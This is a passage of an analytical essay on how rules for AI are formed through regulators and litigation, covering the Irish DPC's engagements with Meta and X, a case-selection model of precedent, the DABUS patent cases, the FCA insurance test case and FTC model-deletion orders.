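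The September 2026 report covers about 180 AI products and services. The Data Protection Commission (2026) lists Airbnb, Apple, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Pinterest and TikTok among the companies involved. Linkomies writes in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that AI accounts for a quarter of the DPC's engagement with organisations that control personal data, and that generative AI makes up 79% of that work. In 2025, the DPC counted 1,222 supervision engagements in all sectors, AI and otherwise. Of these, 498 were in its multinational technology category. It classed 352 of those as directly related to technology companies, and it made the first contact in 200 of them.

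This gives the DPC a broader view than a judge gets from one lawsuit. It sees products that have not yet harmed anyone and does not have to wait for a claimant. Its view is still limited, because it deals mainly with multinationals that have a base in Ireland. A small developer in Warsaw or Lisbon would normally deal with another regulator.

The most common problem was that companies did not tell people enough about how they used personal data. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, reports that 72% of the supervision staff's decisions involved this issue. Some companies' notices were hard to find or described features people did not use. Other companies had a reason for saying little, for example that criminals could evade a fraud-detection system if they knew how it worked. The DPC holds that the GDPR requires companies to inform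 people before using their data, and that explaining afterwards is no substitute.

Companies' reliance on "legitimate interests" also came up repeatedly. The GDPR lets an organisation use personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest in doing so, needs the data for that purpose, and does not override the rights and interests of the people concerned. AI developers have relied on this provision to train models. The DPC also says that its supervision led companies to collect less data and protect children better, but this is the regulator's own assessment, with no comparison to similar unsupervised products.

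### Meta, X and the limits of advice

The recommendations are not binding. If a company ignores one, the DPC can go to court or open a formal inquiry, which may lead to a fine or an order. Dale Sunderland, one of the three commissioners, told the Dublin conference that companies had accepted the recommendations "for the most part". He gave X, formerly Twitter, as an example of a company that had not.

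The DPC has good reason to prefer persuasion because its formal penalties work slowly. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reported that the DPC had received barely €20 million of about €4.5 billion in fines. A court has to confirm each fine before the company must pay.

Meta's case shows how much the DPC can achieve without a fine. Meta planned to train its large language model on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in the EU. It paused the plan in June 2024 at the DPC's request and submitted new documents in February 2025. Following the DPC's recommendations, Meta gave users more notice, simplified its objection form, and made sure the form worked inside the apps and in every European country. Users could switch all their published posts from public to private to keep them out of the training data. Meta also updated its measures for removing identifying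 details and for filtering the training data and the model's output.

These changes affected users throughout the EU, and the DPC obtained them without proving that Meta had broken the law. The DPC required Meta to report on the safeguards after completing a training run with European data, but stated that it "has not approved or found compliant" Meta's use of the data. It used the same words about LinkedIn, so both companies changed their plans without any assurance that the changes were enough.

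X had already used Europeans' public posts to train its AI system, Grok, when Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) went to court. The posts came from users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), and X processed them between 7 May and 1 August 2024. In August the DPC made an urgent application to the High Court under section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which lets it ask for an order suspending the use of personal data. No lead authority had taken such a step before. On 8 August the DPC announced that X had agreed to stop processing the posts from that period (*The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data*, 2024).

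On 4 September X made that promise permanent by giving the court an undertaking (*High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved*, The Irish Times, 2024), and the court struck out the case on that basis (Data Protection Commission, 2024). An undertaking is a formal promise to a court, and a company that breaks one risks punishment for contempt.

The DPC got what it wanted in about a month, much faster than its formal inquiries usually take. But because X gave way, the High Court never decided whether a company may train an AI model on public posts. The undertaking covered one company and one set of posts. In 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into X's use of European users' data for AI training, so the question was still open even for X.

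A third company planning something similar would not have learned much from these two episodes. The DPC had taken X to court and had let Meta proceed after changes, so the company might conclude that training on public posts is acceptable with the right safeguards. But it would not know which of Meta's changes had mattered, or whether a smaller company needed all of them. The DPC seems to have recognised this problem. In September 2024 it asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection regulators, for an opinion on AI models. The Data Protection Commission (2024) said it wanted clarity and a consistent approach across Europe.

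Confidentiality makes the problem worse. The DPC has described a few engagements in some detail, but for most of the 180 products, outsiders cannot see what the company proposed, what the regulator advised or why. A competitor cannot check whether it received the same treatment, and a user who thinks the advice was too lenient has no ruling to appeal. An American agency, by contrast, has to give public reasons when it decides a case.

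Even the follow-up reports come from the companies. In 2025 Meta began using facial recognition in the EU to catch fraudulent advertisements that misuse pictures of public figures, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) required a report on how well the safeguards were working. Meta said in the report that several public figures and their teams had given positive feedback. The DPC shared the report with other European regulators, who could at least question it, but the public had to rely on the DPC's short summary.

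A supervisor can reduce these drawbacks by publishing what it learns. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) did so in September 2026, but by then some of the advice was five years old. It was quicker on 4 December, when its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) disclosed that several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents or similar tools could reach. The companies promised not to after talks with the DPC, which had begun only weeks earlier. The DPC also stated that training on private communications "is not compliant with the GDPR". It did not name the companies, and a court could reject its opinion. Still, developers can now read the DPC's position on private messages, whereas they would have to infer its position on public posts from what happened to Meta and X.

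## How the choice of case shapes the rule that follows

A developer who looks to the Meta and X episodes for guidance is in much the same position as a lower court with few precedents, because somebody else chose the examples. In *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation*, Dutz, Shao and colleagues (2025) use a mathematical model to study how much power that choice gives a litigator.

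### A model of case selection

The model has a high court, a lower court and a litigator. Each possible case is a point in a space of facts, and ends in a win for either the plaintiff or the defendant. The high court decides cases by a fixed rule, f*. The lower court sees only the cases the high court has decided. It learns its own rule, f, from those cases, and f has to agree with every precedent. The litigator wants the courts to follow a third rule, g. It can't persuade the high court to abandon f*, but it can choose which cases the high court decides, and therefore which cases the lower court learns from.

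The litigator wants f to match g in as many future cases as possible. If D is the distribution of the cases it cares about, it picks precedents that minimise

Pr[g(x) ≠ f(x)], for a case x drawn from D.

In the simplest version, cases lie on a line and the lower court treats a new case like the nearest precedent. The goal is then to minimise the share of cases on which the lower court and the litigator disagree, which Dutz and colleagues call the discrepancy.

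Suppose lawsuits over harmful chatbot advice are scored by how careless the company was, from 0 (very careful) to 1 (reckless). The high court imposes liability above 0.6, but so far it has decided only two cases, one at 0.1 (no liability) and one at 0.9 (liability). Lower courts that follow the nearest precedent will set the threshold halfway between them, at 0.5. The table shows the effect of bringing one or two more cases.

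| New case | High court's decision | Closest precedents on each side | Lower courts' line |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.5, from the defendants' side | No liability | 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 0.7, from the plaintiffs' side | Liability | 0.1 and 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Both | One of each | 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.6 |

If future cases are spread evenly along the line, the choice between 0.5 and 0.7 changes the result in 30% of them. The litigator's choice of case therefore changes the law even though the high court decides both cases correctly by its own rule. Schauer worried about a different problem, that judges would mistake an unusual case for a typical one.

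Some of the effect is permanent. Once a case at 0.5 has set a precedent for no liability, plaintiffs can respond only with cases above 0.6, because they would lose any other case. The lower courts' line will therefore stay above 0.55. Before that precedent, plaintiffs could have brought it down almost to 0.35.

### Losing on purpose and planning ahead

Dutz and colleagues observe that, in the version with cases on a line, a litigator can gain a lot by losing. Suppose there are no precedents yet and lower courts find for every plaintiff. A litigator wants liability only below 0.1, and the high court takes the opposite view of every case, so the litigator will lose whatever it brings. It brings a case at 0.05, argues for liability and loses. The lower courts follow this single precedent and find for every defendant, so they now agree with the litigator in 90% of cases, up from 10%. This works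 only because the lower courts apply one decision to the whole line, which a real court would hesitate to do.

A litigator can also permanently harm its own position by choosing whichever case helps most at the time. Suppose again that there are no precedents and lower courts always impose liability, but the high court's line is back at 0.6. A litigator who wants the lower courts' line at 0.55 could get it there by bringing 0.4 and 0.7. If it thinks only one case ahead, every case a defendant would win looks equally good, since each would reduce the gap between the lower courts' line and its target from 0.55 to 0.45. Suppose it picks 0.54. The closest liability precedent it can ever add is just above 0.6, so the lower courts' line can never come down to 0.57, let alone 0.55.

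Planning two cases ahead may not be enough either. Suppose the line measures how many warnings a chatbot gives. The high court and the litigator both want liability in the bottom third, where there are too few warnings, and in the top third, where there are so many that users ignore them. Lower courts impose liability everywhere, so they are wrong about the middle third. If the litigator brings one case from the middle, the defendant wins and the lower courts stop imposing liability at all, which makes them wrong about two thirds of the line. Adding a second case, from one end, still leaves them wrong about one third, as they were at the start. The litigator needs three cases, and bringing them at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 would give it exactly the rule it wants. Dutz and colleagues also found an arrangement of precedents in which any single new case makes things worse for the litigator, even though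 several together would achieve its goal, so a campaign group that can afford only one lawsuit may sometimes be right not to bring it.

In another version of the model, each case has several features, such as how clearly the company warned its users and how vulnerable they were. The lower court separates wins from losses with a straight boundary, placed as far as possible from the closest cases on either side. If the litigator could invent any facts it liked, it would need only two cases to produce any achievable boundary. Its preferred boundary is achievable only if it points in broadly the same direction as the high court's rule (less than 90 degrees apart) and no existing precedent falls where the two disagree. Real litigators must choose from the disputes that exist, and the paper gives methods for finding the best set.

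### Old precedents and missing reasons

The high court may change its mind, perhaps because new judges arrive. Dutz and colleagues assume that it then discards precedents only when no rule of the permitted kind can fit both them and a new ruling, and that it discards as few as it can. If lower courts follow the nearest case, someone can remove a precedent only by bringing a case with exactly the same facts. If cases have d features and lower courts use a straight boundary, a litigator may need as many as 2d + 1 cases to remove old decisions and establish the boundary it wants. An early ruling on AI could therefore last for years after judges stopped believing in it if nobody brought the right case.

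Dutz and colleagues warn that such a simple model "cannot necessarily tell us anything" about American courts in all their complexity. They assume that the litigator knows in advance how the high court will rule and that nobody else brings cases in the meantime. The example above suggests how much the second assumption matters, since the two sides' cases together put the line at 0.6, where the high court wanted it.

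The high court in the model also gives no reasons. If it explained in the case at 0.5 that liability begins at 0.6, neither side could move the line by choosing cases. Real courts give reasons, but they often avoid saying more than the dispute requires, and Solow-Niederman recommends this restraint for the first rulings on a new technology. She does not discuss the drawback that the less a court says about other cases, the more the rule depends on who picks the next one.

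### Companies that settle the bad cases

Defendants don't usually bring cases, but a company can still put the case at 0.5 before the high court by paying the claimant at 0.7 and refusing to pay the one at 0.5. *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (Galanter, 1974) distinguishes "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, from "repeat players", who expect many similar cases, have little at stake in any one of them and can pursue their long-run interests. An injured driver is a one-shotter and the insurance company is a repeat player. The driver will normally take the money and give up the chance of a useful precedent. The insurer can settle cases that seem likely to set an unfavourable rule and fight those that seem likely to set a favourable one. Galanter therefore expected precedents to favour repeat players.

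His best example comes from Stewart Macaulay's research on American car manufacturers and their dealers. A federal statute allowed dealers to sue manufacturers for acting in bad faith. A dealer who had lost his franchise mostly wanted compensation, while the manufacturer wanted rulings that would guide its staff in future, so it could reasonably spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000. By settling when the facts favoured the dealer and going to court when they didn't, manufacturers controlled which cases the judges saw.

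In the invented example, a chatbot company that settled every claim above 0.6 and fought the rest could raise the lower courts' threshold to 0.75. The people who settled would be paid, but the lower courts would reject later claims between 0.6 and 0.75 that the high court would have favoured.

Galanter called his essay speculative, and he gave several reasons why companies don't manage their cases this neatly. Few lawsuits involve disagreement about what the rule is. A manager may fight a case the company ought to settle, because settling would damage his career. Judges have their own legal tradition, which may lead them to rules that favour one-shotters. And if claimants' lawyers tell each other about settlements, those settlements begin to work like precedents.

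*The Two Motifs of "Why the Haves Come Out Ahead"* (1999), a review of later work on Galanter's essay, reports that a large body of research confirms the relative success of repeat players. Much of that research compares organisations with individuals, as a rough substitute for Galanter's two types. These findings are weaker evidence about precedent, because a company can win most of its cases without changing the law in any of them.

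A large AI developer expects to be in court many times, while a parent who sues over a child's conversations with a chatbot usually goes only once. If the developer settles with the parents who have the strongest evidence, courts will hear mostly the weaker claims. But news publishers, record companies and privacy groups also expect to be in court again, and they can refuse a settlement if they would rather have a ruling.

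### DABUS and the question nobody else was asking

A claimant who insists on a ruling can still choose the wrong case. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, owns DABUS, an AI system that he credits with inventing a food or drink container with a fractal surface and a flashing light for attracting attention in an emergency. Ryan Abbott, a lawyer, leads the Artificial Inventor Project, which used these inventions to test whether an AI can be an inventor. In testimony to the US Senate, Abbott (2023) described the project's work as including "a series of pro bono legal test cases". He told the patent firm GJE that companies kept asking him what would happen if an AI invented something, and that he could only predict an answer because "there's never been a case on this".

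According to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Patent*, the project filed first in Britain because the patent office there could examine whether its two inventions were new and useful before considering who had made them. The project named the AI system DABUS as the inventor only after both had passed this preliminary examination. It later filed in 18 jurisdictions. If an office refused the application, nobody could easily blame the quality of the inventions.

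The project also kept the facts simple. In Australia, Thaler and the Commissioner of Patents agreed that DABUS had devised the inventions without human control. A single judge accepted in 2021 that an AI could be an inventor, but a larger bench of the Federal Court of Australia reversed his decision the next year. The bench noted that Thaler owned the computer and the copyright in the source code, and paid the running costs. These facts might have helped make him the inventor in law, but the parties had agreed that he wasn't, so the question "remains undecided".

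Thaler then asked Australia's highest court to hear the case. Patentology's *DABUS Down* (2022), a blog post by Mark Summerfield, a longtime skeptic of patents on machine-made inventions, quotes the hearing at length. One judge complained that without argument on whether a human could be the inventor, "we are groping in the dark". The Commissioner's lawyer could not make that argument because of the agreed facts. The court refused to take the case, calling it "not the appropriate vehicle" for the questions Thaler wanted to raise.

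British judges did decide the case, but on the same narrow basis. In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), all five justices of the UK Supreme Court held that an inventor under the British statute must be a natural person, and that owning DABUS gave Thaler no right to a patent. They did not address whether advances made by an AI acting alone should be patentable. Gowling WLG's *Patent applications must identify human inventors* notes that Lord Kitchin, who wrote the judgment, said the outcome "might well have been different" if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

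Thaler tried something close to this in a related application, and it failed because of his earlier honesty. The IPKat's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025) reports that two days after the Supreme Court's judgment he named himself as the inventor, while still maintaining that DABUS had conceived the invention. The patent office refused this, and in September 2025 the High Court agreed that his statement was obviously defective. The judge had some sympathy for him, since other applicants may be naming a human for inventions that an AI made, and the patent office has no reason to question them. The Court of Appeal declined to hear the case. The facts Thaler had chosen to get one question answered prevented him from taking the easier route afterwards.

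The Artificial Inventor Project reported the status of Thaler's applications in each country as of 6 March 2026. He had lost for good in the United States, Australia, Japan, Israel, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia, as well as Britain. The European Patent Office's appeal board had once seen no reason why the owner or user of an AI system should not name himself as inventor, but in February 2026 it upheld the refusal of an application in which Thaler had done so. Appeals were continuing in Canada, Brazil, South Korea, New Zealand and China, and applications in India and Singapore were awaiting a first examination. South Africa had granted a patent in 2021, but its patent office does not examine the substance of applications.

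Stephen Thaler's most useful results came from Germany and Switzerland. In 2024 Germany's highest civil court held that an inventor must be human but need only have caused the invention to be made, and sent the application back to the patent office. A Swiss federal court took a similar approach in 2025. Both courts declined to accept Thaler's AI system, DABUS, as an inventor, but they gave companies that use AI in research a way to obtain patents.

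Thaler brought a parallel case on copyright. He said that another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, had made a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* on its own, and he listed the system as the author. The US Copyright Office refused to register the picture. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal because the Copyright Act requires a human author. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) welcomed the ruling but expected its practical effect to be "thin", since the court said that this requirement does not bar copyright in works people make with AI. The Supreme Court declined to review the case on 2 March 2026, as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) reports. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) notes that the Court can take up the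 question in a later case.

Thaler's cases all concerned works with no human contribution. Most people who use AI to design a product or make a picture do contribute. They write instructions, reject bad results and edit the good ones, and they need to know how much of this is enough to make them the inventor or author. They can learn from Thaler's losses that they should name a human, but the American and British rulings don't establish what that human must have done. A less dramatic case, about someone who had made a modest contribution and wanted credit for it, would have helped more people.

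### The British insurance test case

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, chose its cases differently in 2020. Many businesses had closed because of Covid-19 and claimed on their insurance for lost income. Most small firms' policies covered only interruptions caused by property damage, but some also covered infectious disease or closure by a public authority. Some insurers paid claims under these clauses and others refused.

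The FCA went to court on the policyholders' behalf under the Financial Markets Test Case Scheme, which lets the courts settle a question that matters to a whole market. Eight insurers agreed to be defendants. Claims Magazine's *Supreme Court backs policyholders in major business interruption win* (2021) explains that the FCA chose them because their policies raised most of the issues in dispute. According to the FCA, the sample contained 21 types of policy, and the result could affect 370,000 policyholders with 700 types of policy from 60 insurers. The courts considered the wordings on the basis of agreed facts, as a summary on JD Supra notes, so no policyholder had to give evidence about a particular closure.

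The FCA started the case in June 2020, and the High Court gave judgment on 15 September. Both sides then appealed to the Supreme Court, skipping the Court of Appeal. The Supreme Court heard the appeals in November and gave judgment on 15 January 2021 (Hausfeld, *Supreme Court backs policy holders in FCA test case*), about seven months after the case began.

The High Court found cover under 12 of the 21 policy types. The Supreme Court dismissed the insurers' appeals and found cover under two more types. It also held that insurers could not reduce a payment on the grounds that the pandemic would have hurt the business anyway. The insurers had relied heavily on a 2010 decision known as *Orient Express*, which the Supreme Court ruled was wrong. That ruling may also help people with claims after storms and floods. The judgment did not settle how much any policyholder should receive.

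### What an AI test case could copy

The easiest feature to copy is the use of many examples at once. In the invented chatbot dispute, suppose the closest precedents are at a (no liability) and b (liability). The high court's line lies somewhere between them and the lower courts draw theirs at the midpoint, so the lower courts can't be wrong by more than (b − a)/2. With precedents at 0.1 and 0.9, the maximum error is 0.4. If a regulator brought cases at 0.5, 0.55, 0.6, 0.65 and 0.7 together, and the high court's line fell within that range, the maximum error would be 0.025, and a litigator on either side would have very little to gain by choosing the next case. Real disputes can't be scored this precisely, but a regulator could still look for examples on both sides of the likely line and several close to it.

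An AI test case would also need two sides that are willing and able to disagree. The FCA put the policyholders' arguments as strongly as it could, and the insurers had strong reason to oppose them. In *DABUS*, neither party wanted to argue that Thaler was the inventor. One of the Australian judges raised the possibility of appointing a "contradictor", a lawyer who would make the missing argument. A court could appoint one in an AI test case if a developer and a regulator had agreed on too much.

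Agreed facts are harder to copy. They saved time in the insurance case because the dispute was mainly about what the contracts meant, and everyone knew the government had told businesses to close. They would suit a question such as whether a disclaimer protects a company when its chatbot gives the wrong price. A court could consider 20 disclaimers in much the same way as 21 insurance policies. But if the question is whether a developer tested its model properly before release, the parties will probably disagree about what the tests found and what the developer knew. If they agree on those facts to save time, they may remove the part judges most need to examine, as Thaler did.

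The scheme the FCA used is for financial markets. It might cover a dispute over whether insurance pays for losses caused by an AI agent, but most AI disputes would need another procedure, as well as companies willing to take part. The insurers in the FCA's case faced thousands of separate claims and could save money by having the main questions answered once. A developer that expects few claims, or cheap settlements, has less reason to cooperate.

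Ireland's dispute over training AI on public posts might have made a suitable test case, but neither X nor Meta needed a ruling. If Irish procedure allowed it, the Data Protection Commission and several developers could have put a range of training plans before a court. One plan might have used adults' public posts with an easy way to object, another might have left out the objection form, and a third might have included posts from closed groups.

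Even a successful joint case binds few companies. CMS's *Business Interruption Insurance and Covid-19* notes that the insurance judgments bound the insurers that had agreed to take part, and that the FCA expected the judgments to be "persuasive guidance" on similar policies. Because the FCA already supervised the other insurers, it could tell them to review their policies against the judgment, which it did, and it worked with them on paying claims. A campaign group that won a similar ruling against eight AI developers would have to persuade other developers to follow it, or sue them.

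## FTC orders to delete AI models, and whether they last

Unlike the Financial Conduct Authority, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no continuing contact with most of the companies under its authority. For an order against one company to change what others do, the FTC mostly has to rely on the other companies' lawyers to read it.

The FTC's main power comes from section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Deception means misleading reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, a substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefit to them or to competition. Section 5 doesn't mention training data or AI. The Commission has worked out what the section requires through cases, most of which end in consent orders, not court rulings.

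Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, two American privacy scholars, argued in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that these settlements nevertheless work as a common law. The FTC had by then been bringing privacy cases for more than fifteen years, and they had produced hardly any court judgments. Yet privacy lawyers studied its complaints and orders much as they would judicial decisions, and advised clients to avoid whatever the agency had last objected to. Solove and Hartzog also thought the orders had developed as case law does. The FTC began by holding companies to their own promises and later came to expect certain practices regardless of what a company had promised.

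When a company settles with the FTC, no judge explains why the company was wrong. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the FTC pursue a hotel company for poor data security, but agreed with the company that earlier consent orders had been of little use in working out what the law required. Common-law courts are also reluctant to abandon their earlier decisions. The FTC's orders to delete AI models test whether the agency shares that reluctance, because the Commission's entire membership has changed since it issued the first one in 2019.

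### Why delete the model

Algorithmic disgorgement is a remedy that makes a company delete models or algorithms built with unlawfully obtained data or otherwise tainted by illegality. Ordinary disgorgement takes away a wrongdoer's profits, even if they exceed the victim's loss. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025) gives the example of an embezzler who invests $100,000 of an employer's money in a property that rises in value to $150,000. The employer may be able to claim the whole property. Similarly, a company that trains a model on photographs it had no right to use still benefits from them if it has to delete only the photographs and can keep the model.

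Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, became the remedy's best-known advocate. The law firm Mintz (2024) reports that she based the remedy on the Commission's power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law". She told Digiday, in *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*, that she wanted remedies that changed the incentives behind illegal data collection.

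The FTC's financial remedies are weak. It generally can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5. For decades it used another part of the statute, section 13(b), to ask courts to make companies repay consumers, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court held that section 13(b) does not allow this. According to the FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), a statement to the Senate, most of the money the agency recovered for consumers in fraud cases over forty years came through that provision.

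Margot Kaminski reviewed Lee's article and another on the subject for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. She suggests that Slaughter and her fellow commissioner Rohit Chopra may have been building a replacement. That might explain why the FTC used deletion more often after 2021, but not where the idea came from, since the agency had already ordered deletion in one case and announced it in another before the Supreme Court ruled.

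Some statutes, including the main children's privacy law, allow fines, but a large company may treat a fine as a cost of doing business. Meredith Whittaker, a former FTC adviser, said in CyberScoop's *The FTC's biggest AI enforcement tool* that $5 million means nothing to such companies and that "the data and the models are where the money is". The more valuable a company's model is, the more it loses under a deletion order. Ben Winters, a privacy lawyer, said in the same article that a company with poor records of its training data may have to delete more than it otherwise would, which gives companies a reason to keep good records.

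These predictions are plausible, but the early orders don't test them well. Cambridge Analytica had closed before the FTC sued it, the photo app Ever no longer exists, and the education company Edmodo had suspended its American service before it settled. A profitable developer might react differently if it stood to lose its main model.

### What a model owes to its data

Each batch of training examples slightly changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. After many batches, no separate part of the model corresponds to a particular photograph or voice recording. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals told CyberScoop that developers haven't designed AI systems to be returned to an earlier point.

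In principle, a developer could measure what some data contributed by training the model again without it. If v(D) is the model's score after training on all the data, D, and v(D∖S) is its score without a subset S, then S contributed

v(D) − v(D∖S).

Measuring what a subset of the training data contributed by retraining the model without it requires a new training run for every subset, and the result can mislead if sources overlap. Suppose a facial-recognition model scores 60% when trained only on lawful photographs, 80% when either of two unlawful collections is added, and 82% when both are added. Retraining the final model without either one of the collections lowers its score by only two points. If separate regulators examined the two collections, each could conclude that its own hardly mattered, although together they added 22 points.

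The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, deals with this by averaging each collection's contribution across every order in which the developer could have added the collections. A adds 20 points if it comes before B and two if it comes after, so its share is 11 points, as is B's. But n collections can form 2ⁿ combinations, so an exact calculation soon becomes impractical as n grows. The result also depends on the test, since photographs of children may add almost nothing to a model's average accuracy but a great deal to its accuracy on children.

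The FTC avoids these calculations by ordering companies to delete any model they developed "in whole or in part" with the unlawful data. The legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule, because even a small amount of unlawful data can require deleting the whole model. He considers the rule disproportionate for large language models, where one source may be a tiny part of the training data. *Ordering Model Deletion* (Wilf-Townsend, 2024) gives the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI as an example.

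He would have courts ask how much of a model's value comes from the unlawful data, according to Kaminski's Jotwell review. If the share were small, a court could still order deletion after considering how culpable the company was, what hardship the order would cause, and whether filtering the model's output or trying to make it "unlearn" the data would be enough. Kaminski replies that deletion is attractive partly because nobody has to put a price on a privacy violation, and that a test of value would bring back similar disputes over valuation. The test would also favour a developer that took a little unlawful data from each of many sources, if courts considered the sources one at a time.

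### The orders from 2019 to 2023

Cambridge Analytica was a political consulting firm that used a Facebook app to collect information on more than 50 million people, most of them friends of the app's users. Users were told that the app would not collect identifiable information, but it collected their Facebook IDs. In July 2019 the FTC announced a complaint against the firm and settlements with Aleksandr Kogan, who developed the app, and Alexander Nix, the firm's former chief executive. Both men agreed to delete the data and any work product that came from it.

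Cambridge Analytica had shut down the year before and did not contest the case. The FTC found it liable on all three counts based on the undisputed facts, and gave it ten days to delete the data and anything that originated from it, including "any algorithms or equations".

This is the only early FTC deletion order that was not a settlement, but the Commission heard no opposing argument before deciding it, and no court reviewed it. Because it isn't a consent order, it could in principle help the FTC seek civil penalties from another company that knowingly copied the deception, but it would not let the FTC make that company delete its models.

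In 2017 Everalbum, which ran the photo app Ever, introduced a feature that used facial recognition to group pictures of the same person. The feature was on by default, although the company's website implied that it was off unless a user turned it on. Until April 2019, only users in Texas, Illinois, Washington State and the European Union could turn it off. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had also used customers' pictures to develop its own facial-recognition technology.

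In 2021 Everalbum agreed to delete the numerical representations it had made of people's faces without their consent, along with any models it had developed with users' biometric information. Chopra called this "an important course correction", Digiday reported, because the FTC had let Facebook and YouTube keep their algorithms in earlier settlements. Lawyers at Orrick, Herrington and Sutcliffe told companies that the remedy was "here to stay". They were treating a settlement as a guide to the law, as Solove and Hartzog had described.

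The FTC's next four orders on training data and recordings mostly concerned children or the home.

| Case | What the FTC alleged | What the company agreed to delete |
|---|---|---|
| WW/Kurbo (2022) | A weight-tracking service for children from the age of eight collected their data without proper parental consent and kept it too long | Data without parental consent, and models developed with children's data |
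| Edmodo (2023) | An online education platform collected children's data without proper parental consent | Improperly collected data, and models developed with it |
| Ring (2023) | Amazon's camera company promised security while giving hundreds of employees and contractors access to customers' videos | Certain recordings and face data from before March 2018, and models developed with them |
| Alexa (2023) | Amazon kept children's voice recordings too long and did not fully honour requests to delete data | Certain children's data, location data and voice recordings, but not existing models |

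In each of these cases, the company agreed to the order before a federal judge signed it, so the judge didn't have to decide whether the FTC could have imposed deletion on a company that refused. The cases over Kurbo, Edmodo and Alexa also relied on the children's privacy statute, which is more precise than section 5 about what a company must do before collecting data.

Lee points out that after Everalbum the FTC began to order companies to delete models without alleging that they had trained any on the unlawful data. Some of these orders may therefore have destroyed no models. Other companies could still take such an order as a warning, but it would be weak evidence of whether the FTC could make a developer give up a product it depended on.

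### Rite Aid and the wrong model

In December 2023 the FTC extended the remedy to a different kind of wrong. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, had used facial-recognition systems from two suppliers to look for suspected shoplifters. Staff added pictures of suspects to a database, and the systems alerted them when a customer's face seemed to match one.

The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, controlled the quality of the pictures, trained staff properly, kept track of false alarms or considered that errors might fall more heavily on women and people of color. In one incident, staff stopped a Black woman after the system matched her to a picture of someone they had described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Employees also stopped and searched a child because of a false match.

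Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for five years. It also agreed to delete the photographs and videos it had collected for the system and any models derived from them, and to tell companies that had received the images to do the same. Again a judge signed the order without having to rule on the theory.

The FTC objected to how Rite Aid had used the pictures. Lee notes that the agency did not directly allege that the company had collected them unlawfully. Yet the deletion clause covered models trained on the pictures, which weren't necessarily the models that had misidentified customers. If a supplier had trained its system without Rite Aid's pictures, the clause didn't require anyone to delete it, and the supplier could keep selling it to other shops.

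Lee concludes that people use one name for two remedies. The first is deleting a model because of its training data, which stops a company from profiting from a wrong even if the model is harmless. The second is deleting a model because it hurts people, which is closer to a product recall and may be justified even if the developer obtained all the data lawfully. The Rite Aid order applied a remedy designed for unlawfully obtained data to a complaint about harmful use.

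Her distinction also helps to show whom deletion hurts. Many businesses may build products on one large model, so deleting it because one of them misused it would hurt the others, while the business responsible might switch to another supplier. Regulators who recall ordinary products have a range of options, from warning labels and small repairs to a halt in production and refunds. According to Kaminski's Jotwell review, Lee accepts deletion for egregious conduct or very serious potential harm but thinks many cases call for something milder. For Rite Aid, the five-year ban fitted the harm much better than the deletion clause, since it stopped the company from making the same mistakes with another model.

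### What a court might object to

*LabMD v. FTC* (2018) involved a medical laboratory in Atlanta that refused to settle with the FTC. An employee had installed a file-sharing program on a work computer, exposing a file with personal details of about 9,300 patients. The FTC decided that the laboratory's poor security was unfair and ordered it to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme.

A federal appeals court assumed that LabMD's conduct had been unfair but threw out the FTC's order as too vague to enforce, because it did not require the company to do or stop doing anything specific. If the agency accused LabMD of disobeying, experts for the two sides would disagree about what was reasonable, and a judge would have to decide what the order meant while deciding whether to punish the company for breaking it. The FTC later made its security orders more specific.

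An order to delete a named model or a particular set of photographs would probably survive this objection. The words "developed in whole or in part" could be harder to defend. A developer might use a model trained on unlawful photographs to label lawful ones, then train a new model on those labels. It might copy only the old model's design, or use the old model's mistakes to decide which new pictures to buy. A company that faced penalties for guessing wrong could reasonably ask which of the resulting models it had to delete.

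The FTC could fix much of this by naming the models or listing the kinds of derivation it means. A defendant might also cite *AMG Capital* to challenge the FTC's authority to order deletion at all, but Wilf-Townsend thinks the remedy could survive that decision because it isn't a payment and concerns the company's future conduct. Few companies will want to spend years litigating the question. The FTC filed its complaint against LabMD in 2013. The laboratory eventually won, but it had stopped testing patients' samples more than four years earlier.

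### The Rytr reversal

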